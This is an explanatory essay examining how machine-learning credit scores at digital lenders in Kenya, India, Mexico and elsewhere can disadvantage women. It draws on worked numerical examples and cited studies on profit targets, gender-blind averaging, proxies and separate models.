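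Smith's term "situated priorities" describes goals that people form partly from their own outlook and partly from the demands of the institutions they work in, and then build into technology. A researcher at an organisation that invests in lenders told Smith that companies' agreements with investors include growth targets, and that companies say they would need more resources to check for fairness or reach more excluded customers. Venture capital investment in fintech companies fell by 42% in 2023, which made funding harder to find. The president of one start-up thought nearly all of Smith's interviewees worked for companies that were losing money. Some companies trained their models to estimate both default risk and lifetime value, which is the revenue expected from a customer minus the cost of acquiring and serving them.

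Companies under similar pressure still differed. One had set up the only ethics committee Smith found, and a manager there had read industry reports on fairness before choosing how to measure it. This fits the idea of situated priorities, because the manager's own interests mattered as well as the market. But the idea gives belief in objectivity a smaller role. If investors' targets keep a company from thinking about gender, investors could change its behaviour by adding a target for women, without anyone there having to change their mind about whether machines are objective.

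### Would other developers build other models?

Smith also draws on postcolonial scholars, who study how Western institutions came to decide which knowledge counts, and she traces numerical credit scores to Western notions of trustworthiness. If American banking and Silicon Valley ideas explain the design of these models, people with other backgrounds should design them differently. Mwesigwa and colleagues partly tested this in Nairobi. Between February and November 2025, Mwesigwa, a Ugandan former technology journalist, observed four start-ups there and interviewed 30 people in and around the industry. Mwesigwa and colleagues warn against seeing local companies as copies of Silicon Valley, and say that some of these companies' techniques have since spread abroad.

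These modellers relied partly on their own judgement. A consultant who had worked on an early Kenyan credit score said that a lender with no repayment records starts with "expert guesswork", in which experienced staff assign points to traits they think matter. Moonshot's data scientist once spent four hours reading transactions to understand how people earn, spend, save and bet. He preferred to use fewer than 20 features and dismissed companies' boasts of using thousands as public relations. When a Silicon Valley start-up hired a Kenyan team to label 50,000 text messages, the team suggested adding sports betting and food to the categories.

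Some of them also doubted the data and the scores. A bank's product manager admitted that the payment records his bank reconstructed from phones were not fully accurate. A man who had developed risk models abroad said that credit scores "literally mean nothing", partly because in Kenya, having no history of formal borrowing can be a good sign.

Yet their models, like those of the Californian companies, used cash flow, betting and traces of how people use their phones. Moonshot treated it as suspicious if one phone had sent 20 loan applications in ten days from four different numbers. This rule may well catch fraud, but Mwesigwa and colleagues point out that phone sharing is common in rural areas and among poorer people in towns. Smith's interviewees said that women are more likely than men to use a shared phone, so a rule that local experts designed could also work against women. The Kenyan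 study doesn't report how the start-ups treated gender in their models. It does show that developers who doubt the objectivity of scores and know the country well can still choose many of the same features as the Californian companies.

A change of priorities made a clearer difference. In 2022 the Kenyan government launched the Hustler Fund, which makes small digital loans to people whom other lenders neglect. An engineer who had worked at a large telephone company told Mwesigwa and colleagues that the fund dropped betting and account turnover, two of the usual features, because existing scores excluded most of the population. He put the fund's repayment rate at well below 40%, compared with about 60% for mobile loans generally. Dropping the features may explain part of the gap, but the president had also announced that the fund would not report defaulters to credit bureaus, which gave people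 less reason to repay.

Competition explains some choices that might look like faith in data. Safaricom, the company behind Kenya's dominant mobile-money service, controls most of the country's payment records. Start-ups that can't get those records reconstruct payment histories from the text messages customers receive after each transaction. These start-ups would have a reason to do this even if they thought the histories had many gaps.

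The law, rather than developers' assumptions, may explain why models leave out gender. Coots and colleagues give this reason for the American models, and an interviewee in India told Smith that using gender in lending was illegal there too. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American lenders apply the law. Many described a separation between the people who build models and the people who test them for discrimination. The builders had no access to data on protected characteristics, because the company didn't want anyone to put race or ethnicity into a model. One lawyer said that people in the industry don't think they can use a borrower's demographics when building a model, even to reduce discrimination.

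These American lenders don't follow Silicon Valley's advice to leave it to the machine either. Most first check whether each variable is a protected characteristic and whether it has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. Some sort variables into red, yellow and green lists. Red variables are forbidden, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. A count of selfies would presumably not qualify as green. So accepting any variable that predicts repayment can't simply be an American habit, and it may owe as much to looser rules in the countries where the apps operate.

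The American case also suggests how to tell the two explanations apart. Lenders may leave gender out of a model because the law requires it or because they trust the machine, but those that trust the machine have no reason to compare results between groups. Lenders following the law can still have a separate team make that comparison, and Black and colleagues found such teams at all the regulated lenders whose staff they interviewed. Lack of interest in results therefore distinguishes Smith's explanation from the legal one. Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller institutions, and legal caution may have affected what people told them, so their findings may not extend to American start-ups like Smith's companies.

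Developers' beliefs also do not easily explain why women's share of borrowers differs between countries. Interviewees at two companies in India told Smith that women made up 20% to 30% of borrowers. A company in Kenya reported about 35%, and lenders in Mexico and the Philippines reported figures closer to half. A data scientist whose company lends in Kenya, Mexico and the Philippines said that the proportions differed among those three markets. Smith observes that the gaps vary more by country than by company and roughly follow national rankings of gender equality. Of 146 countries, India ranked 129th, Kenya 75th, Mexico 33rd and the Philippines 25th.

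Since the companies mostly share the gender-blind approach, that approach alone can't explain why women get fewer loans in India than in Mexico. Smith can answer that her theory predicts this difference, because a model whose makers ignore gender will reproduce more inequality where there is more of it. But the same pattern would appear if the models treated every applicant correctly and fewer women applied in India, either because fewer of them have smartphones or because men handle the family's borrowing. The share of women among borrowers doesn't show which explanation is right. One East African company has recently made its credit assessment available on basic phones, partly to reach more women. If it kept its model the same, the change in its share of women borrowers would give some idea of how much of the gap comes from access to the app and how much from the score.

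## Why it matters whether the model maximises repayment or profit

A lender's records of amounts, dates and fees don't determine which outcome a model should predict, so someone at the company has to choose. Suppose the Nairobi trader borrows $20, owes $23 after a month, and pays it three weeks late with a $1 late fee. Her loan can be labelled accurately in three ways, depending on the target. If the target is default, she may count as a success, because the lender got its money back. If it is on-time payment, she counts as a failure. If it is profit, she counts as a better customer than someone who paid on time, because the lender earned an extra dollar.

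Whether a borrower pays on time depends partly on what the lender does after making the loan. In an experiment reported in *Gender Differences in Reactions to Fintech Loan Collection Mechanisms*, Huang (2024) randomly varied the reminder texts sent to 17,545 borrowers on a lending platform. Reminders reduced late payment, and women responded more than men to messages that applied social pressure. A lender that changes its reminders could therefore change how often women pay late compared with men, and a model trained on the new records would make predictions as if the difference came from the borrowers.

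### When the safer borrower ranks lower

Each target favours different people. A target based on default favours anyone who eventually pays. One based on paying on time favours punctual borrowers, who the lenders Smith interviewed said are more often women. Profit per loan favours people who borrow large amounts or pay extra fees. Lifetime value, which covers the whole relationship with a customer, favours people who keep coming back and cost little to recruit.

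In an invented example, two borrowers each pay a 10% fee if they repay, and the lender loses the whole loan if they default. A woman borrows $50 and has a 4% chance of default, so the lender's expected profit is 0.96 × 5 − 0.04 × 50 = $2.80. A man borrows $120, has a 9% chance of default, and pays $3 in late fees on average, so the expected profit on his loan is 0.91 × 12 + 3 − 0.09 × 120 = $3.12. A model that maximises profit ranks him above her, even though he is more than twice as likely to default.

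Which customer ranks higher depends on the measure. In the rows covering several loans, both customers are assumed to keep borrowing on the same terms until they default or reach the limit.

| Measure | Woman | Man | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of default | 4% | 9% | Woman |
| Profit on one loan | $2.80 | $3.12 | Man |
| Profit on one loan, ignoring late fees | $2.80 | $0.12 | Woman |
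| Profit per dollar lent | 5.6 cents | 2.6 cents | Woman |
| Profit over up to five loans | $12.92 | $13.03 | Man |
| Profit over up to ten loans | $23.46 | $21.17 | Woman |

Almost all of the lender's profit on the man's first loan comes from his late fees. The woman earns the lender more per dollar lent, which would matter most to a lender with limited funds. Over a long enough period, she also earns the lender more in total, because he is more likely to default and drop out. So maximising profit doesn't automatically favour the riskier borrower.

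A lower rank also does no harm by itself. A lender with plenty of money would approve both applicants, since it expects to profit from both. But if recruiting each customer costs $3 and the lender counts only the profit from the first loan, it expects to lose 20 cents on the woman and gain 12 cents on the man. It therefore approves him and rejects her, even though she is more likely to repay.

She ranks lower on a single loan partly because her loan is small. If she borrowed $120 and her risk stayed at 4%, the expected profit would be $6.72, more than double his. But lenders help decide how much people borrow. If a lender has offered women small loans, its records will show little revenue from women, and a model that predicts revenue from those records may keep ranking them as less valuable customers. If women asked for small loans because that was all they wanted, the same records would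 be a better guide to the revenue they will bring in.

### What lenders said about lifetime value

Two large lenders told Smith that lifetime value is a key part of their credit assessment. A manager in California said that her company uses it to decide whom to approve, and that the decision depends partly on how long the company is willing to wait for a positive return on a customer. In the invented example, a start-up that needs revenue soon might look only a few loans ahead and prefer the man, while a lender with patient investors might prefer the woman.

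Smith's interviewees said men tended to take larger loans and pay late more often. Smith suggests that where these habits produce more revenue, lifetime value "may be a contributing factor" in scores that favour men. This commercial preference would not be new, since lenders preferred richer customers who could take larger loans long before they had machine learning.

This explanation doesn't require anyone to be mistaken about machines, since a manager could know that the model ranks customers by revenue and want it to. Belief in objectivity becomes relevant if the company then describes the result as a neutral measure of creditworthiness. An applicant refused for being unprofitable might think that the lender doubted her honesty or her ability to pay. Checking the model's default predictions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the lender could predict women's defaults correctly and still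 rank women lower for bringing in less money.

The best figures on whether women are less valuable customers come from *Her Fintech Edge*, a 2024 report by the International Finance Corporation that Smith cites. Among fintech companies that did not tailor products to women, 38% said that women's lifetime value was higher than men's, compared with 63% of companies that did. The other 62% of companies without tailored products did not necessarily find men more valuable, because some may have found no difference. But the 38% show that a lifetime value target would not push every lender towards men.

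The 25-percentage-point gap might mean that products designed for women make women more profitable customers, or that companies design such products where women are already profitable. To tell which, a researcher would need to compare women's lifetime value at the same companies before and after they introduced the products. If the products do make women more profitable, then women's lower lifetime value at other companies partly reflects what those companies chose to sell.

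### A fairness rule based on losses and revenue

The California manager's company also used the equal loss ratio, the only numerical fairness measure that Smith's interviewees described explicitly. A loss ratio compares what a lender loses on a group's unpaid loans with what it earns from that group. The manager considered it unfair to collect more revenue from a group than its risk justified. The company could correct this by lowering that group's interest rate or raising everyone else's. Coots and colleagues also use profit to judge whether loan prices are discriminatory, but in an outside audit.

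The rule would help the woman in the invented example. On 100 loans like hers, the lender expects to lose $200 and earn $480, a loss ratio of 42%. On 100 loans like the man's, it expects to lose $1,080 and earn $1,392, a ratio of 78%. The lender is charging the women too much for their risk. To equalise the ratios, it could cut their fee from 10% to about 5.4%, or raise the men's to about 21%, assuming the new prices didn't change who borrowed or who repaid.

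However, the manager said that she mainly compares margins across groups of customers with different levels of risk, and does little to balance margins between women and men. Suppose a low-risk group includes women with a 4% chance of default and men with a 6% chance, all paying the same fee. The group as a whole could have the same loss ratio as every other group while the women in it paid for some of the men's defaults. The company would notice only if it calculated the ratio separately for women and men.

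The rule also leaves out people who don't get loans. A lender could approve 900 of 1,000 men and 10 of 1,000 equally safe women and still have the same loss ratio for both groups, because refused applicants produce neither losses nor revenue. The ratio doesn't show whether women got smaller loans than they asked for, either. Because late fees count as revenue, a group that often pays late can have a low loss ratio even if the fees are causing its members trouble.

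A lender that follows the rule when setting prices but chooses customers by profit could undo some of the benefit. At a fee of 5.4%, the expected profit on the invented woman's loan falls from $2.80 to about 58 cents. The lower fee helps her if she gets the loan, but it also gives the lender less reason to approve her.

### Higher prices for women on a Chinese platform

Smith's main precedent for gender bias caused by a profit target is *Fintech and Gender Discrimination* (2023), by Yongqiang Chu, Chunxing Sun, Bohui Zhang and Daxuan Zhao. The paper studied a Chinese peer-to-peer lending platform, a website where investors fund loans to individual borrowers. It found that women's interest rates went up when the platform began using machine learning to help set rates. Women were less likely than men to be put off borrowing by a higher rate, so the platform could earn more by charging them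 more. The algorithm had not judged them to be riskier borrowers.

For example, suppose that 100 women and 100 men each consider borrowing $100, and that everyone has a 2% chance of default. At a fee of $10, the lender expects to make 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = $7.80 on each loan. If 80 people in each group accept, it expects to make $624 from each group. At a fee of $12, it expects to make $9.76 on each loan. If 76 women still accept but only 60 men do, it expects to make about $742 from the women and $586 from the men. The lender therefore profits most by charging women $12 and men $10, even though their risk is identical.

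A lender that set prices only by predicted default would have no reason to do this, but one seeking profit could do it without knowing anyone's gender, if its other data helped predict who would accept a higher price. Checking the risk predictions for errors wouldn't uncover it, because those predictions could be perfect.

The Chinese finding supports the general claim that pursuing profit can hurt women, but it gives much less support to Smith's suggestion that using lifetime value lowers women's ranking. A customer who accepts a higher price with the same risk is more profitable, so this platform had a reason to want female borrowers, and the harm to them was the higher price they paid. Two other studies of Chinese peer-to-peer platforms are consistent with this. *Gender Discrimination In Online Peer-To-Peer Credit Lending* (2017) found that women were more likely than men to get funding,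 but paid higher interest rates despite defaulting less. Researchers writing for ADBI, the Asian Development Bank's research institute, found that loans to women on a leading platform were less likely to default and had a higher expected profit. A model that ranked applicants on such a platform by expected profit would probably rank women higher than men, though some of that profit might come from overcharging them.

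### A similar profit from either target in Mexico

Predicting default instead of profit may cost lenders little, which would weaken the objection that they can't afford to ignore profit. *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues, 2026) used monthly records of what each account earned and cost RappiCard, the Mexican credit card business of the Latin American delivery app Rappi. It found that a model predicting profit made about as much money as a model predicting default.

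In the earlier version that Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2025) presented under the same title, the default model earned more, and that version helps explain why the profit model had no advantage. The data covered about 155,000 cards held by people with little or no credit history, 38% of them women. Customers counted as defaulters if they fell at least 60 days behind during their first 12 months with the card. When comparing a random defaulter with a random non-defaulter, the default model would rate the defaulter as riskier about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The profit model predicted whether a card would make any profit, and it was right only about 60% of the time in the equivalent test.

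Profit was harder to predict because it depends on several kinds of behaviour. The average card brought in about 63 pesos a month in interest, and the lender wrote off about 53 pesos a month in bad debt. Shops paid the lender 37 pesos for card purchases, but 36 of those went on customer rewards. The ideal customer would carry a large debt, pay interest on it and never default, but little in the data predicted who would do so. Defaults caused most of the losses, so a model that screened out defaulters also screened out most unprofitable customers.

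Late fees brought in only 12 pesos a month, less than a quarter of the bad debt. This is some evidence against the idea that lenders profit from unreliable customers, at least for this product. The invented man's late fees were large enough to make him more profitable than a safer borrower, but fees on that scale may be unusual. RappiCard also didn't adjust interest rates to the risk of customers without a credit history. To find the most profitable rates, it would have needed experiments on how rates affect borrowing and default, so the study doesn't show how much a lender could gain by pricing as the Chinese platform did.

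Two models can make the same total profit while approving different people. A lender with two such models could choose the one that served women better, with little loss of profit. But the researchers measured profit over the first 12 months of a credit card, which is a very different product from a month-long loan of $20. A phone-based lender that expects customers to take dozens of loans might get a different result.

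### How to test the link to women's smaller loans

Smith's link between lifetime value and women's smaller loans remains a hypothesis. Several of her interviewees said women tend to get smaller loans, but did not make clear whether lenders offered women less or women chose to borrow less. Her thesis also compares women's and men's loan sizes at one Kenyan lender, but loan sizes alone don't show which explanation is right, because they depend on both what the lender offered and what the customer wanted.

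A proper test would need each applicant's gender, the amounts requested, offered and borrowed, the price, payment dates, late fees and the lender's costs. Researchers could then take women and men who had requested the same amount and score them all with two models, one predicting default and the other lifetime value, keeping the total available to lend the same. If lifetime value is part of the cause of the gap, women should get larger offers under the default model. If the gap stays the same, the cause is more likely to be something both models share, such as features that favour high incomes. Recalculating lifetime value without late fees would show how much those fees contribute to the gap.

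A lender can't tell from old records how a woman who borrowed $50 would have handled $120. It could find out more by randomly assigning new applicants to one model or the other, then comparing what women and men were offered under each model and what they later repaid. This would require recording applicants' gender, which some of the companies in Smith's study refuse to do because they want to be fair.

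## How a model that never sees gender can misjudge women

A gender-blind model can give women worse scores for two reasons. Women may have less of what raises a score, such as income or formal work. Women may also repay better than men with the same features, but the model gives both the same estimate, which falls between the two groups' actual risks and so overstates the women's. A lender can have either problem without the other, and fixing one can make the other worse.

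### Features that women have less of

Low-income women in developing countries often lack the credit histories, property rights and formal earnings that credit scores usually rely on, according to *The Impact of a Women-Specific Credit Scoring Model*, a project summary from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials. The project was in the Dominican Republic, where the law recognises the husband as head of the household and gives him exclusive ownership of the family's property. A wife there could therefore manage money well for twenty years and still have none of the family's property in her own name.

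Alternative data hasn't solved this. According to the IFC, women are still underrepresented among borrowers despite the new ways of scoring them.

A woman without formal earnings may really be a riskier borrower, so a lower score isn't necessarily a mistake. The model misjudges women when a feature means something different for them than for men. *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (Caire and Fernandez Vidal, 2024), a guide for lenders from the World Bank's financial inclusion group CGAP, gives the example of land, houses and cars. In many places women are less likely to have these registered in their names, but they may use them through their families. Not owning a house might therefore reveal much less about a woman's finances than about a man's.

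A lender could check this by comparing the repayment rates of women who own property and women who don't. If the rates are the same, owning property doesn't predict whether women repay, and the model has no good reason to give women lower scores for not owning it.

### Averaging over women and men

Suppose that 1,000 past borrowers look identical in a lender's records, with the same income, handset and apps. Of these, 200 are women with a 5% risk of default and 800 are men with a 10% risk. Ten women and 80 men default, so a gender-blind model predicts a 9% risk for every borrower with these features. That is the correct average for the group, but it overstates the women's risk by four percentage points and understates the men's by one.

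To put this generally, let x stand for a set of features and w for the share of women among the people who have them. Let r_W be those women's risk of default and r_M the men's. The blind model's estimate is the weighted average:

blind risk = w·r_W + (1 − w)·r_M

Subtracting the women's true risk gives the amount by which the model overstates it:

blind risk − r_W = (1 − w)·(r_M − r_W)

In the example, this is 0.8 × 5, or 4 percentage points. The model understates the men's risk by w·(r_M − r_W), or 1 point. The error is smaller for men because there are more of them, so the average is closer to their true risk.

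If women and men with the same features default equally often, the error is zero, no matter how few women are in the records. If the women default more often, the error reverses and the blind model underestimates their risk. A lender can measure this difference in risk only if it knows which borrowers are women. In the formula, w is the share of women in the records used to train the model, which may differ from their share of current applicants.

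Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 8%. If another 1,000 people with the same mix and features apply, it refuses them all, including 200 women whose actual risk is well below 8%.

The lender could try to fix this without telling the model anyone's gender. It could duplicate women's records, or drop some of the men's, until the training data were half women and half men. The model would then learn a risk of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10, or 7.5%, and the lender would approve everyone, including the men, whose actual risk is 10%. The lender would expect 75 defaults and get 90. Rebalancing would get the women their loans, but the model would still overstate their risk by 2.5 points, and it would now understate the men's risk by the same amount.

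### When a proxy helps women

In the example above, a good proxy for gender would give the women their best chance of being judged accurately. Critics of gender-blind models, however, often treat proxies as the source of the harm. The Center for Financial Inclusion gives phone types and installed apps as examples of proxies, and *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) argued that such variables let models trained without gender amplify past inequities.

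Suppose the lender adds features that identify gender correctly for 90% of the women and 90% of the men. Among the 1,000 applicants, the phones of 180 women and 80 men now look like women's phones. Nine of those women and eight of those men would default, so the risk for this group is 17/260, or about 6.5%. The lender approves them. The other 740 people have a risk of about 9.9%, and the lender refuses them.

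| What the model has to go on | Estimated risk | Who gets a loan | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about gender | 9% for everyone | Nobody | 0 |
| No information about gender, but rebalanced records | 7.5% for everyone | 200 women and 800 men | 90 |
| Features that reveal gender 90% of the time | 6.5% or 9.9% | 180 women and 80 men | 17 |
| Gender itself | 5% for women, 10% for men | 200 women | 10 |

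The proxy has to be fairly accurate. With these numbers, if it were right less than about 73% of the time, the group it labeled female would include so many men that the group's average risk would stay above 8%, and the lender would still refuse everyone. Overall accuracy can also be misleading. In a pool that is 80% men, a program that labels everyone a man is right 80% of the time but identifies no women, so it doesn't help them.

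Two common complaints about gender-blind models, that their features reveal gender and that they average women together with men, are therefore in tension. The averaging error is largest when the features reveal nothing about gender and disappears when they reveal it perfectly, so a model can have both problems only in part.

Proxies can still do harm, as they did in Amazon's hiring tool, and a profit-seeking platform could use them to overcharge women. A proxy is also unfair to people who don't fit the pattern. In the example, 20 safe women miss out on loans because their phones look like men's, while 80 riskier men get loans because theirs look like women's. The useful test of a proxy is whether it brings women's estimated risk closer to their actual repayment, and a high correlation with gender doesn't show whether it does.

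### A simulation with and without gender

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, looked for this effect in public data on more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. They trained models under three sets of rules. The first let the lender collect and use gender data, as in Singapore. The second let it collect the data but not use it in individual decisions, roughly as in the European Union. The third banned both, as they described American law.

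Banning gender made discrimination nearly 2.8 times as large, according to Ovchinnikov's own account in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*. The measure is based on positive predictive value, the share of a model's approvals that go to borrowers who repay, so the figure doesn't mean that the lender refused 2.8 times as many women. If that share is much higher for women than for men, the model may be approving women only when they are exceptionally safe borrowers. The figure also doesn't show how large the gap was originally. It could have grown from half a point to 1.4 points, or from 5 points to 14.

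According to *AI Bias*, from the Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada, using gender in one simulation cut women's rejection rate by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged. If a model that didn't see gender rejected 20 of every 100 women, a model that used it would reject between 10 and 14.

Banning the use of gender cost the simulated lender only about 0.25% of its profit. This matters for Smith's argument because a company that watched only its profits would hardly notice that it was turning away good customers.

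Ovchinnikov explains the result with an example similar to the averaging one. In it, women with three years of work experience are as likely to repay as men with five, but women tend to have less experience, and about 80% of past borrowers are men. A model that doesn't see gender therefore treats a woman with three years of experience much like a man with three, and the lender refuses her. The example combines both problems, because women have less experience and the model also underestimates how likely they are to repay at a given level of experience.

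In the journal article, Kelley and colleagues found that this kind of averaging, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias, drove discrimination in traditional models such as logistic regression. In the machine-learning models, discrimination came from the training procedure, which built and selected different features when gender was missing.

Suppose, as an invented example, that women's average risk of default is still 5% and men's is 10%, and that half of each group have children. Mothers default 4% of the time and other women 6%, but fathers default 11% of the time and other men 9%. In records that are 80% men, parents have an average risk of 9.6% and everyone else 8.4%. The blind model therefore marks down mothers, the safest people in the data, because most of the parents are fathers, who are riskier. If the lender rebalances its records to half women, parents and non-parents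 both average 7.5%. Having children then seems to predict nothing, so an automatic search for informative features discards it.

However, machine learning discriminated less than the traditional models, predicted better and made more money. This supports the lenders' case, since a company that replaces an old scorecard with machine learning may well improve matters for women even if it leaves gender out.

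The simulation also tested ways to reduce the damage without using an applicant's actual gender. Rebalancing the records helped, but somewhat reduced profit or accuracy. It also helped to use gender when choosing a model's general settings, such as the number of variables, but not when calculating each score. Guessing gender from other variables worked best. The guesses were up to 91% accurate, and INSEAD Knowledge reports that using them cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. Going from 2.8 back to 1 would be a 64% cut, so if the figures share a baseline, guessing gender did about as well as knowing it. A lender active in several countries could train the guessing program where it may collect gender data and use the program where it may not, though it is unclear whether a court would accept this.

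All of this comes from one company's data, and its loans were not month-long loans of $20. The simulation makes it credible that a model that never sees gender can hurt women by a meaningful amount, and Coots and colleagues found an error in the same direction in a working American model. Neither result shows how large the error is at the lenders Smith studied.

### One model or two

If leaving gender out can hurt women, the obvious alternative is a gender-aware model. The most widely quoted evidence for one comes from the Dominican Republic, where researchers worked with the bank Asociación La Nacional de Ahorros y Préstamos to study about 20,000 low-income people, half of them women. They trained one model on women and men together and another on the women alone. MIT Technology Review reported that 93% of women "got more credit" under the women-only model. Innovations for Poverty Action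 (2019), in *MIT Technology Review on IPA Study on Gender-Specific Credit Scoring*, wrote, more carefully, that 93% of women had higher credit scores. A higher score leads to a loan only if it takes the applicant over the cut-off.

The combined model already used gender, so the study compared two gender-aware approaches, though its result is often cited against gender-blind lending. Sean Higgins, one of the researchers, used death rates to explain the difference to the Financial Alliance for Women in *Gender-Differentiated Credit Scoring*. Young men's death rate rises sharply around age 20, while young women's rises much less. A forecaster who ignores gender will overstate the danger for women of that age. One who subtracts the same amount for women at every age will do better on average but still miss how much wider the gap is around 20.

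The invented example of parents shows the same thing. A simple model that makes one fixed adjustment for gender would estimate mothers' risk at 5.6% and other women's at 4.4%. Its estimates would be right for women on average, but it would still rank mothers as riskier than other women when they are in fact safer. A separate model for women would get both groups right.

Even so, 93% is puzzling. If the combined model had been right about women on average, a better model could not have raised nearly all their scores without sharply lowering the rest. For 93 women to gain one point each, the other seven would have to lose about 13 points each. Either something like that happened, or the combined model overstated women's risk even though gender was one of its inputs. In the later interview, Higgins gave a figure of about 80%, which he said was still preliminary.

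The researchers planned a good test of whether the higher scores were deserved. They would score female applicants with both models and randomly choose who got a loan among the women whom only one model would approve. Six months later, they would compare the women's work, control over assets and experience of violence from partners. The design would also show whether the new model harmed women whom the standard one would have approved. J-PAL reports that 1,928 women applied for the loan, but its summary still describes the results as forthcoming. EGER's *The Impact of a Women-Specific Credit Scoring Model*, an entry in a database of gender and education projects, lists the work as inactive and dates it from 2018 to 2021. The 93% figure therefore comes from comparing scores, and there is no published evidence about what happened when women borrowed.

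Some of the same researchers ran a similar comparison on about 123,000 RappiCard cardholders in Mexico. In their 2024 working paper, Chioda and colleagues assumed that the lender would approve anyone with a predicted risk of 20% or less. Separate models approved 12.3% of the women whom the combined model refused, and refused 4.0% of the women it approved. The share of women approved rose from about 54% to 58%, while the share of men stayed near 55%. The default rate among approved customers rose from 9.8% to 10.2%.

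Here too, the combined model already knew each customer's gender. The separate models also weren't more accurate for women. The combined model correctly told a woman who defaulted from one who didn't 74.4% of the time, and the women-only model did so 74.0% of the time. The researchers call the separate models fairer because they find low-risk women whom the combined model missed. That may be true, but these figures would look much the same if the women-only model were simply a little more lenient. For the researchers' explanation to hold, the women who gained approval must have defaulted at rates within the lender's limit, and the overall default rate doesn't show whether they did.

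USAID (2024), the American aid agency, which helped fund the project, concluded that lenders could address fairness by adopting separate models. Chioda and colleagues have since given the result less prominence. They moved it to an appendix in their March 2025 slides, where the gender comparison still had the old accuracy figures even though their main model had improved. The abstract of the 2026 journal version doesn't mention gender and instead reports the comparison of default and profit models. Researchers cut findings for many reasons, including space, so these changes don't refute the result, but they do make it a weak basis for advising lenders.

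### What happened at two African banks

Caire and Fernandez Vidal compared gender-aware scoring with a truly blind model, which the Dominican and Mexican studies did not do. They used 15,138 purchases on credit from TymeBank, a digital bank in South Africa. About two-thirds of the borrowers were women. Loans went bad for 6.4% of women and 8.1% of men, meaning that late or missing payments made the loans unprofitable.

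The bank's own scorecard is gender-blind, and its records fit the averaging formula. In the third of five risk bands, 7.3% of all loans went bad, compared with 6.7% of women's and 8.5% of men's. Treating everyone in that band alike overstates women's risk by 0.6 percentage points and understates men's by 1.2. The error is smaller for women because most of the borrowers are women. In the safest band, 2.5% of women's loans and 1.9% of men's went bad, so a gender-blind estimate understates women's risk there.

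Caire and Fernandez Vidal then asked which of these borrowers the bank could have kept if it had wanted only 5% of its loans to go bad.

| Approach | Women approved | Men approved | Women's bad loans | Men's bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model, one cut-off | 78.6% | 78.9% | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| Blind model, separate cut-offs | 88.5% | 68.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Gender in the model, one cut-off | 84.6% | 75.4% | 4.7% | 5.6% |
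| Separate models | 89.6% | 69.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Every gender-aware approach approves more women and more people in total, but part of the women's gain comes from approvals that men lose. Under separate models, the approval rate rises by 11 percentage points for women and falls by 9 for men. With twice as many women as men, the total still goes up. At a bank with mostly male customers, the same changes in approval rates could reduce the total.

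Separate models also do only about one point better, for each group, than a gender-blind model with separate cut-offs. So most of the benefit came from correcting the general level of women's scores, and very little from modelling differences in how women and men behave. This doesn't favour Higgins's explanation, though both models used the same credit bureau data, and richer data might reveal more differences. A lender could get most of the improvement by setting separate cut-offs on its existing model, provided it records gender and can legally use it.

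TymeBank never used any of this. AB Bank Zambia is the only one of these cases with real loans. It built its first scorecard for very small loans in 2019 and gave women extra points. Gender was one of 14 characteristics and made up about 5% of the maximum score. Between 2012 and 2019, women had received 57% of these loans, and 5% of women's loans had gone bad, compared with 7% of men's. From 2020 to 2023, the bank made more than 16,500 loans with the scorecard. Women received 60% of them, and the share that went bad was 3.5% for women and for men.

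Equal rates suggest that the extra points were about the right size. The evidence that they helped more women get loans is weaker, because a three-point rise over several years might reflect a change in who applied, and the bank had no comparison group. The bank often sent riskier applicants through a longer traditional review and counted their loans separately, which explains the overall fall in bad loans.

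Gender-aware scoring also has dangers. Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told MIT Technology Review that allowing gender and race in models would make it easier for bad actors to discriminate in ways that are hard to police. He also feared it could harm trans and non-binary people. AB Bank Zambia uses gender data to add points for women, but another bank could use the same data to deduct points from them.

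### Refused applicants leave no record

Experience corrects only some of a lender's mistakes about women. A lender that underestimates a group's risk lends to its members, loses money and discovers the mistake, but a lender that overestimates the risk refuses them and never learns how they would have repaid. Retraining the model the next year doesn't help, because the new repayment records come only from people the old model approved.

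The error can reinforce itself if refusals discourage women from applying, because their share of the records then falls. In the first example, a drop from 20% women to 10% would raise the blind estimate from 9% to 9.5%, so the model would overstate women's risk by 4.5 percentage points instead of 4.

The missing records also limit the studies. RappiCard's earlier rules had approved only 136,062 of 686,277 applicants, so Chioda and colleagues trained their models on about a fifth of them. Caire and Fernandez Vidal could show TymeBank refusing fewer women as it became stricter, but they couldn't show it lending to women it had previously turned away, because nobody knows whether those women would have repaid. The bias can also favor women. If a bank used to approve only women who were exceptionally safe borrowers, a model trained on them might be too optimistic about women in general.

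The remedy is to approve some applicants the model would refuse. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) studied a digital loan in Nigeria for which some applicants were approved at random, whatever their credit score. After about three months these people reported greater well-being, though the researchers ruled out any large change in income or spending. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* describes a trial at First Macro Bank in the Philippines that also used credit scoring to assign loans at random. Both trials measured how loans affected borrowers, but the same method can show how applicants who score below a cut-off repay.

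A lender can test inexpensively whether the women it refuses have a 9% or a 5% risk of default by lending $20 each to 500 of them. It should see about 45 defaults in the first case and 25 in the second, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Even 45 defaults would cost it $900.

A lender that doesn't record gender could run the trial and learn nothing about women. If it approved all 1,000 people in the first example, it would see the 90 defaults its model predicted, but it would not notice that only 10 women had defaulted instead of the 18 the model implied. Even an honest, well-designed experiment could strengthen its staff's belief that the machine is objective.

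### What "encoded gender norms" leaves out

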